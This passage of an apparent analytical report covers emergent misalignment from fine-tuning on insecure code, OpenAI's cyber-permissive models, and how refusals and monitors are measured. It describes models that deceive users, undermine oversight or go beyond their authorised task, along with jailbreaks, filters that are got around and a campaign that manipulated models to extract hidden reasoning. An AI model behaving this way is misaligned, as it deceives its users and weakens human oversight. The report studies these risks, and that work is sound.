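That is an impressive result, but the researchers give no skill scores for these models to support their claim that the method preserves technical usefulness. The running times also give some reason for doubt. Mistral took 69 minutes to complete the tests before tuning, 112 after training on the original data and 65 after training on the reworded data. ElZemity and colleagues attribute the longer time to detailed answers replacing quick refusals. By the same reasoning, the models trained on reworded data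 may have refused many requests, and a model that refuses almost everything scores well on most of these tests. It is also unclear why legal warnings would improve a model's reasoning about prime numbers.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Another experiment from 2025 included the missing comparisons. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected. But in conversations unrelated to programming, it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

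The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. The best-known figure, about 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Betley and colleagues trained other models on two control datasets:

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned on unrelated questions? |
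|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Code with an undisclosed flaw | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code | No |

The educational models were trained on the same answers as the misaligned ones, and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant that writes insecure code on request need not be malicious, whereas one that adds a flaw nobody asked for is deceiving the person it works for.

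This control matters for security training because much of the material looks dangerous out of context. An exploit written for an authorised test may contain code similar to a backdoor slipped into a customer's program, but the two teach a model different things about how to treat its user. A developer can therefore include flawed code without necessarily making the model malicious, as long as the examples make clear who asked for the flaw and why.

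Dubiński and colleagues later found an exception to this result. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the educational data, then asked them unrelated questions in a prompt that, like the data, mentioned a class and said the material was for legitimate purposes only. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so without the added text. Asked about gender roles, one answered that women belong in the kitchen. With the same prompt, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%. The effect is modest and varies between models, but it could appear in the conversations a security model is built for, because security professionals often tell a model that their purpose is legitimate.

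### Lost refusals, a new role or forgetting

Fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment without undoing a model's training to refuse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. After training on incorrect answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so lost refusals can't explain the result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise distinguishes a model that complies with harmful requests it would once have declined from one that misbehaves across many unrelated subjects.

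Forgetting alone is also a poor explanation. If any long spell of narrow training made a model forget how to behave, the secure and educational datasets should have caused similar harm. Recovery was also surprisingly quick. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure examples and trained it further on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead cut them to 0.5%. A model could hardly relearn good behaviour in general from so few examples about one subject, so it must have kept most of that behaviour.

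Some ordinary deterioration does occur. Schreiber and Goldstein found that secure code also made models slightly less aligned, so they measured emergent misalignment as a difference,

Δ = A(secure) − A(insecure),

where A is a model's average alignment score, from 0 to 10, after training on each kind of code. For DeepSeek-V3.1, Δ was 3.1 in one run and 4.4 in another. The subtraction matters for security models too, because a drop in safety after fine-tuning may have little to do with security.

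Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence for a change of role. They broke GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic or style, and looked for those that became stronger after training on incorrect answers. One of them responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

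On this account, a model learns many kinds of character during general training. Fine-tuning on flawed answers then strengthens the characters most likely to give such answers, so the model also takes on their other behaviour. This fits the educational control, because a helpful teacher might write the same flawed code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a related finding that different misaligned models converge on a shared internal representation. Training may reach general bad behaviour more easily than bad behaviour limited to one task.

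Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening individual features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. But the fine-tuning had also weakened features connected with the model's identity as an assistant, so a more specific kind of forgetting is still possible. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training erodes alignment the model already had. Wang's experiment doesn't rule this out, since the version of GPT-4o without refusal training had still learned to be an assistant. The two accounts may describe the same change, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still treats the cause as an open question.

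For CyberLLMInstruct, lost refusals are the most natural explanation, because the training data consists of answers to requests that a model would normally decline. Like the educational control, the reworded data changed the framing and was meant to keep the technical content. But it also added warnings to the answers, so it teaches the model caution directly, which the educational data did not.

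### Security models that refuse more

Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) built security models with a gentler recipe in *MiST*. They collected vulnerability records, catalogues of attack and defence techniques, detection rules and security guides, and had a general model turn them into textbook chapters, questions and explanations. They mixed in 50,000 general examples. After training on this material, the models learned from both general and security instructions, and finally from general examples of better and worse answers, a step called preference training. Results for the model with 8 billion weights, in per cent, were:

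| Measure | Qwen3-8B, the general model | MiST after instruction training | MiST after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests, average | 48.6 | 62.4 | 61.7 |
| General tests, average | 82.5 | 84.5 | 85.8 |
| Safe responses to requests for help with attacks | 75.8 | 89.8 | 85.3 |

Skill and safety both rose, although the final step, meant to improve alignment in general, reversed some of the safety gain. The comparison is indirect because MiST-8B started from an earlier version of Qwen3-8B trained only to predict text, not from the finished assistant, so it had few safeguards to lose. It probably learned its safeguards from the instruction data. The result shows that a model can learn to handle harmful requests safely after security training, but not that existing safeguards survive that training. The version with 32 billion weights started from a finished assistant and would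 have been a better test, but Ovadia and colleagues report safety scores only for the smaller model. They call that evaluation preliminary and say it does not establish safety against persistent attackers or attacks that use tools.

Foundation-Sec-8B, another open security model, shows a similar pattern. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), its instruction-following version had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning. Yet the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that this version passed 95% of the cases in HarmBench, a test with malicious requests, while the general Llama 3.1 8B passed 62.75%. The same report gives 93% for a newer reasoning version with suitable standing instructions and 98.25% when a separate model, Llama Guard, filters its conversations. Neither the instructions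 nor the filter is part of the model's weights, so these safeguards depend on whoever runs it.

Safe-response rates also don't measure whether a model still helps with legitimate security work. A model can score well by refusing everything that mentions malware, including an analyst's request to explain a sample. Developers would need to test both legitimate and harmful requests to show that a model had kept its safeguards and remained useful.

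Other remedies change the training process. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models as they trained on insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps, before it showed significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the new skill. They could not inspect intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, to 3% of the usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the performance on the task. Early stopping would be worth trying with CyberLLMInstruct's ten training passes, though models may lose their refusals at a different stage of training.

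Some methods aim specifically to preserve a model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the internal patterns linked to refusal while a model learns a new task. In tests on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, attacks succeeded about as often as they did on the original models, and performance on the new tasks was competitive. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) instead transfers such a pattern from the original model's weights to the fine-tuned model after fine-tuning. These methods are a poor fit for a cyber-permissive model, because its developer wants fewer refusals in security work and the usual number elsewhere.

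### What carries over to frontier models

The collapse in the CyberLLMInstruct experiments is a poor guide to what would happen to a frontier developer's security model. ElZemity and colleagues trained mostly small models on attack descriptions alone, with no safety training afterwards. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a similar objection to narrow fine-tuning experiments in general, that they are an unrealistic substitute for full training. A frontier developer can mix in other data, train for safety afterwards and test the result before release. The quick recovery of Wang's GPT-4o suggests that some of the damage is easy to repair.

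Larger models are not necessarily safer, however. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only the two largest finished assistants, DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion weights and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. They also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. A developer who first tested a dataset on a small model could easily miss the problem. Other data, such as bad medical advice, can affect much smaller models too. Wang and colleagues cite a model with 14 billion weights that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

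Mixing in harmless data can also hide the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they told it to write its answers as a Python string, as if it were completing code, the rate was 22.3%. Training on harmless data after the insecure code worked much better. With 10,000 harmless examples, the rate under the same coding prompt fell to 0.41%, compared with zero for a model that hadn't been fine-tuned.

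A general safety test is therefore not enough for a security model. Testers should also include questions about honesty, medical advice or the treatment of other people in security tasks where the prompt contains disassembled code and the user claims to have authorisation.

Reinforcement learning raises a further concern. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, and the version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary one. A cyber-permissive model that keeps its other safeguards lies somewhere between these two, and a developer could accidentally reward it for wrong answers if the check used to grade them is weak.

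In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems did not become broadly misaligned, but deceived and undermined oversight more often. A security agent has more room to act on such habits than a model that only answers questions, because it runs tools and attacks systems on its user's behalf. Testing whether the agent stays within its authorised scope, as OpenAI did for its GPT-6 Cyber models, is therefore more relevant than asking it another set of harmful questions.

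## GPT-5.4-Cyber: a frontier model fine-tuned for binary analysis, and who may use it

On 14 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for security work and offered only to vetted customers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes two changes: a lower "refusal boundary" for legitimate security work, which means the model declines fewer requests, and "binary reverse engineering capabilities" for examining compiled software without the source code. The announcement includes no training data, training method or score for binary analysis, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4-Cyber reads binaries better than GPT-5.4 or only refuses less often.

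### Newly learned or newly permitted

OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether fine-tuning gave the model new skills or made it refuse less. The company calls the model "cyber-permissive", which concerns refusals, but also writes that it fine-tuned the model for "additional cyber capabilities". Those capabilities could include tasks that the standard model was able to do but refused. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) reported that the standard GPT-5.4 does not offer binary reverse engineering, which could be true for a customer whether that model lacks the skill or refuses the request.

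GPT-5.4 could already do some of this work before fine-tuning. It found some of Quesma's hidden backdoors and solved about half of the UK AI Security Institute's expert tasks. Fine-tuning may have improved this skill.

Three weeks later, OpenAI published better evidence, though about a different model. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the general model GPT-5.5 does binary reverse engineering for approved customers once OpenAI relaxes its classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests. These customers don't need GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less. Permission is therefore the likelier explanation for GPT-5.4-Cyber too, but this isn't certain, because GPT-5.5 is a stronger model than GPT-5.4 and may have picked up the skill in its general training.

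A direct test would compare GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Cyber on unfamiliar binaries that both attempt, with the outside classifiers off. Two government bodies were in a position to run one. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced that the company had given the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate its skills and safeguards. Customers' success stories are much weaker evidence. If GPT-5.4-Cyber finishes a job that GPT-5.4 declined, the difference could come from greater skill or just from fewer refusals. A success would be more useful as evidence if GPT-5.4 had tried to analyse the same binary and got it wrong.

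Vetting users gives less protection if the fine-tuning mostly removed refusals, because anyone who gets around the general model's safeguards, as the UK institute's testers did with GPT-5.5, gets much the same skill without being vetted. If the fine-tuning added a lot of skill, restricting access to the specialised model is worthwhile even if the general model's safeguards fail.

### Why OpenAI ties permission to the user

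OpenAI set out the reasoning in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), when it started the access programme. The same request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them. A model that responds based only on the text has to refuse some honest people or help some dishonest ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its restrictions had hindered good-faith work.

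To decide what to allow, the company uses information from outside the request. In April it argued that risk depends not only on the model but also on the user, the trust signals around that user, and the level of access. On this view, general models with ordinary safeguards can be available to everyone, while riskier capabilities require stronger verification and more insight into how people use them.

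This also explains why OpenAI places stricter controls on permissive models than on more powerful general ones. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the company's two usual layers of protection, as applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and classifiers monitor for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to a weaker model. OpenAI expected versions of these safeguards to be enough for its upcoming general models. A cyber-permissive model lacks much of the first layer, so OpenAI concluded that such models need "more restrictive deployments and appropriate controls".

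Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the policy as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use their most sensitive skills. A week earlier Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 40 organisations. OpenAI planned to reach thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and argued that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

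But OpenAI still decides who gets access. In April it promised clear, objective criteria and, over time, automated checks. By the end of November, its help page on the programme listed the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" as one of the factors it considers. That criterion requires OpenAI to judge how useful an applicant is, and a large security company will meet it more easily than a hobbyist who maintains one library.

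### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

Trusted Access for Cyber began on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for their teams, and researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Approved users were still banned from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised testing.

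In April OpenAI added access tiers. Everyone who passed the basic check got existing models with fewer safeguard interruptions. Customers willing to provide more proof that they were defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which went first to security vendors, organisations and researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* put the number of initial GPT-5.4-Cyber users at a few hundred.

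OpenAI also warned that it might limit use of the permissive models under Zero Data Retention, which means it does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. It had the same concern about access through other companies' platforms, where it may not see who the user is or what the work is for. Zero Data Retention creates a conflict in binary analysis, because a company examining a confidential product has good reason to want no copy kept, while OpenAI needs some record to notice misuse. OpenAI has since loosened both limits. Daybreak, as it now calls the programme, is available through Amazon's cloud service, and customers with Zero Data Retention can use the newer GPT-6 Cyber if they set up a further measure called Private Safety Processing.

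In May, OpenAI illustrated the access levels for GPT-5.5 by publishing responses to the same prompts at different levels. The first prompt asked for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in a web programming tool. GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards declined and offered defensive help, such as a check for affected versions, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit. The next prompt asked for a test of the exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, and GPT-5.5-Cyber complied, although its reported result came from a local test service.

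OpenAI divided access into two tiers on 10 August, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue lifted the external classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, and was meant for malware analysis, code review, incident response and most other defensive work. Daybreak Red added the Cyber models, for people who develop exploits or test defences by attacking them. Blue left the model's own refusals in place. On OpenAI's test of especially risky requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% with Blue access, up from 1.5% without it.

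The tiers have become more complicated as the general models have improved. At the end of November, OpenAI listed them as follows:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
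| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

GPT-5.4-Cyber is no longer on the list. Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends to most defenders, now has no effect on the newest general models unless the customer also has Red. In April, OpenAI expected ordinary safeguards to be enough for a wide release of stronger general models. It has since released them widely, but it treats unrestricted use of them much as it treats use of the Cyber models.

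After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's Codex app, the user then also has to turn it on for a request. Customers may use it only for internal work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into a product.

### Who gets left out

On the day of the April announcement, the software developer Simon Willison objected that although anyone could start the basic check with a photo of a government identity document, the best tools required a separate application form (Willison, 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*). He saw little difference between OpenAI's programme and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations. The first participants that OpenAI named, two days later, are consistent with his view. Eight of the 17 are banks or investment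 firms, and most of the others are large technology or security companies.

OpenAI has taken several measures to help smaller defenders. It committed $10 million in credits for its models, with the first grants going to four specialist security firms, and its free scanning service had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects by April. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a further $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the company has also offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government and supplies models to NATO.

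These programmes make access cheaper, but they don't make independent researchers eligible for the highest tier. By the end of November, individuals could apply only for Blue, with a few exceptions. For malware analysis the loss may be small, since GPT-6 Astra attempted most of SRE Bench's malware with its ordinary safeguards on. The loss may be larger for firmware, because Astra had no graded run on any firmware binary. An independent researcher who studies the security of home routers would probably meet the same refusals and has no regular way to apply to have them lifted.

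### Stolen accounts

An attacker may find it easier to steal a vetted account than to pass the identity check. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. A check that stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones would admit 10 attackers and 9,405 defenders, and turn away 495 defenders. If attackers then stole one in 500 of the defenders' accounts, they would gain about 19, almost twice as many as they got by applying. In this example, a stricter identity check would help less than better login security, and it would exclude more honest people.

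OpenAI has tightened its login requirements in steps. From June, individuals using its most permissive models needed protection against phishing, in which a fake website collects a person's login details. From 1 September, every individual Daybreak account needed a physical security key. The key responds only to the genuine website, so a password stolen through a fake one isn't enough to log in. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that OpenAI arranged special prices for two models of key.

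The key doesn't protect the account if the owner lends it out or if an intruder controls the owner's computer after login. The rule also covers individuals, while Red is now a tier for organisations. In May OpenAI let organisations declare that their own login systems resisted phishing. For GPT-6 Cyber, it verifies the customer's security setup and accepts requests from the customer's software (API requests) only if they come from approved network addresses. An attacker would then need access to the customer's network as well as a stolen key.

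### Identity is not authorisation

Verifying a user's identity does not establish whose computer they plan to test. In an example from OpenAI's May announcement, the prompt named a live server without indicating who owned it, and GPT-5.5-Cyber proceeded because the account had permission. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that wider access requires more confidence about which systems people target and whether they have authorisation.

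Authorisation is especially hard to check for work on binaries. An analyst who tests a website can get written permission from the owner of the machine it runs on. An analyst who takes apart a router's firmware may own the router, but any flaw they find exists in every other router of that model. Analysts who study malware don't ask its author for permission.

OpenAI relies on legal declarations, limits on approved use, and monitoring. Declarations mainly deter people with something to lose, such as employees of registered companies. Monitoring can catch someone who moves from reading firmware to attacking strangers' routers through the model, but not someone who uses the model's findings to carry out the attack with other tools.

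Vetting users also doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes. In August OpenAI warned that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". An agent can go beyond its task even when an honest analyst starts it. OpenAI therefore advises customers to isolate these agents from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to have a separate automatic review check risky actions before the agent takes them.

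### Models that anyone can download

Restricting access to GPT-5.4-Cyber matters less if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. In February, OpenAI itself predicted that many models with strong cyber skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight models. People can run open-weight models, like REx86, without an account.

OpenAI aims to give defenders a head start, and its August announcement describes a "narrowing window" in which they can prepare. That head start was still considerable on unfamiliar binaries. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, fully solved none of the binaries in SRE Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved three in ten. But the gap can shrink quickly. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞,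 2026).

The head start that vetting gives defenders helps only if they use it to repair software. Many owners of old firmware cannot install a fix even when one exists, so they may not benefit from the extra time.

### Copying the skill through the model's answers

Open-weight models can also catch up with guarded ones through distillation, in which a developer sends one model many prompts and trains another on its answers. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that developers can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. The method is common and often legitimate. REx86, for example, was trained partly on GPT-4o's answers. OpenAI uses the term "adversarial distillation" for copying without permission. *Adversarial Distillation*, by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, explains that the copy may have the original's skills without its safeguards.

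Unlike the use of stolen accounts, copying a model gets around vetting without any single request having to look dangerous. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports an experiment on this. A teacher model of GPT-6 Astra's class worked through programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model. One learned from summaries of the teacher's reasoning, which ordinary users can see, and the other from the full reasoning, which OpenAI hides. Both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning.

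日本時事新聞 gives the students' scores on two security tests, in per cent. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws, for example in software that browsers use. The reasoning budget limits how much text a model can produce while it works:

| Test | Stage | Reasoning budget | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9 | 20.3 |
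| ExploitBench | After | Largest, about 520,000 tokens | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest, about 520,000 tokens | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With the large reasoning budget, the student that saw the full reasoning did better on both tests. OpenAI concludes that full reasoning from authorised work can teach skills that apply beyond that work, and that hiding it limits how much others can copy. The result reversed with the small budget, possibly because this student had learned to reason at length and ran out of space. The experiment used only one starting model and one training procedure, and OpenAI plans to vary both.

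The same figures also show that hiding the reasoning gives limited protection. On both tests, the student that had seen only summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the other student had scored before it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that data easily obtained from commercial models could improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden text, once reinforcement learning followed. OpenAI still measured a gap of 8 to 10 points at the largest budget, but it applied only light reinforcement learning, and a copier could apply more.

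OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a July 2026 operation that manipulated the company's models into revealing protected reasoning. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by the time OpenAI stopped it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI attributed the core of the activity to people working for the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but published no technical evidence and cited security reasons for withholding more. Neither account indicates that the operators obtained reasoning from a Cyber model or about compiled programs.

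OpenAI now trains its models to recognise attempts to extract their reasoning, screens both requests and answers, and closes groups of linked accounts. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original defences and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra's. The company has not published how often the new defences block legitimate requests. They also inconvenience honest developers, because if their software shortens or edits earlier parts of a conversation, the model loses its later reasoning and has to redo it.

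O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding a model's reasoning because customers pay for it and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. For binary analysis, the harm from hiding it is real but limited. An analyst can't read why the model identified a function as an encryption routine, but can still see which functions it opened and which tools it ran, and can check the program's instructions directly.

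## GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber: fewer refusals or more skill?

OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber without a score for binary analysis, but it published test results for its next two security models. It trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released in May 2026, mainly to refuse less. It trained the June update of that model and GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, for skill as well. Comparisons with the general models suggest that the extra training greatly reduced refusals but had a smaller, uneven effect on skill.

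### From a permissive preview to training for both

OpenAI described the May preview as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks". It did not intend the preview to be significantly more skilled than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to do better on every test. The first users were defenders of critical infrastructure.

Fewer refusals can still make a model much more useful, especially for long jobs. In *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an electrical and computer engineer, thought GPT-5.5-Cyber looked better suited to work with many steps, such as finding a bug, proposing a patch, running tests and trying again. That mattered more to him than benchmark gains. If a model has a 10% chance of declining each step, it gets through ten steps only 35% of the time. An equally skilled model that never declined would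 finish almost three times as many of these jobs.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, introduced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber as more permissive and more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on 10 August. OpenAI built it on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it to find zero-day vulnerabilities, develop exploit chains (attacks that combine several flaws) and refuse fewer risky requests.

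Those skills match a weakness that OpenAI had found in Sol a month earlier. In tests reported in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol searched widely used software for flaws for days at a time and found many ways to crash it. Sol was worse at judging which crashes deserved more work and at turning them into something an attacker could control.

### How refusals distort a score

The background section split a test score into two factors:

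observed success = chance of attempting × chance of succeeding when attempting,

or S = a × s for short. When two models take the same test, the ratio of their scores is

S₂ / S₁ = (a₂ / a₁) × (s₂ / s₁).

A large rise in the share of requests a model attempts can look like a large rise in skill. In an invented example, two models receive the same 1,000 authorised requests for a working exploit. The general model attempts 20 and succeeds with 8. Its permissive variant attempts 950 and succeeds with 380. Both succeed in 40% of their attempts, so the variant is no more skilled, but its success rate across all requests is 38% instead of 0.8%, or 47.5 times as high.

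Success per attempt can mislead too, because models don't refuse tasks at random. Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Two equally skilled models can each solve 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. The first refuses all the hard tasks because they look more dangerous, so it solves 40 of its 50 attempts, or 80%. The second attempts everything and solves 50 of 100, or 50%. The second model looks much less skilled, although both solved 40 of the 50 easy tasks, the only ones they both attempted.

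### The completion-rate test

OpenAI has a test that comes close to measuring a by itself, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It consists of requests for advanced and risky work, such as developing exploit chains, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer. OpenAI counts how often a model responds to them. These were the results in August:

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
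|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, without system-level safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password protection and decrypts a browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other two models declined. Sol declined both with and without the system-level safeguards.

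OpenAI chose requests that its general models are supposed to decline, so these rates don't describe everyday security work. Sol attempted nearly all the binaries in SRE Bench. The 95.0% figure counts responses, which can include exploits that don't work, so it isn't a success rate.

In a direct comparison with its base model, GPT-5.6-Cyber's extra training raised completions from 2.0% to 95.0%. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* therefore described the main change as compliance, not raw intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had met persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

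The effect of GPT-5.5-Cyber's training is harder to judge, because the model should be compared with GPT-5.5 rather than Sol. Sol seems to be stricter about refusing requests. On OpenAI's cybersecurity safety test with examples from real use, Sol scored 98.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 92.8%. GPT-5.5 might therefore have completed more than 2% of the risky requests without special training.

### Where the refusals sit

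Sol has OpenAI's usual two layers of protection, trained refusals and separate monitors. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is too high. Other classifiers monitor Sol's internal activity while it writes, and if they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer for a check.

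Removing the second layer raised completions by only half a percentage point, so Sol itself refused about 98% of the requests. Those refusals are in its weights. OpenAI can lift the outside monitors for an approved customer without changing the model, but it has to train the model further to remove the refusals. This is why Daybreak Blue wasn't enough for customers who develop exploits.

The monitors could still be strong despite the small gap, because removing one layer changes nothing if the other would stop the same request. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) saw the outside layer work largely on its own when they had AI agents write exploits for 898 real vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's outside filters off, but made no progress towards an exploit with them on. The filters stopped 88.2% of its runs before it had used a single tool, and the rest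 never got past initial exploration.

OpenAI's safety tests of Sol show even more clearly that success can change while skill stays the same. OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, that worked on many different requests. When blocking was off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in the CyberGym test with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. When blocking was on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

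Whether a model declines a request also depends on the context. Sol declines 98% of the requests in the completion-rate test, yet in August it had the best result on ExploitBench, where the goal is to take control of a browser's JavaScript engine. A model is evidently less likely to decline an exercise in a closed test environment than a request for a tool that decrypts someone's cookies. A completion rate from one test therefore can't serve as the value of *a* in another.

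### What refusals can explain about the June scores

OpenAI compared the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber with GPT-5.5 on three tests of skill. The first was CyberGym, which covers 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects (Lee and Brumley, *ExploitBench*, 2026). An agent succeeds mainly by writing an input that triggers the known flaw and crashes the program.

In the second test, SEC-bench Pro, the agent also has to find the flaw. It receives the source code of a large program and is told which parts are relevant and the broad type of vulnerability, but it gets no patch or crash report. It then has to write an input that demonstrates the flaw.

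ExploitGym starts where CyberGym stops, with an input that triggers the flaw. The agent must turn that input into an exploit that runs code without permission. To prove that the exploit works, it must retrieve a secret it could not otherwise read. A second AI agent then checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 of Wang's tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120.

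The last column of this table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse if refusals alone explained the difference:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Refusals needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
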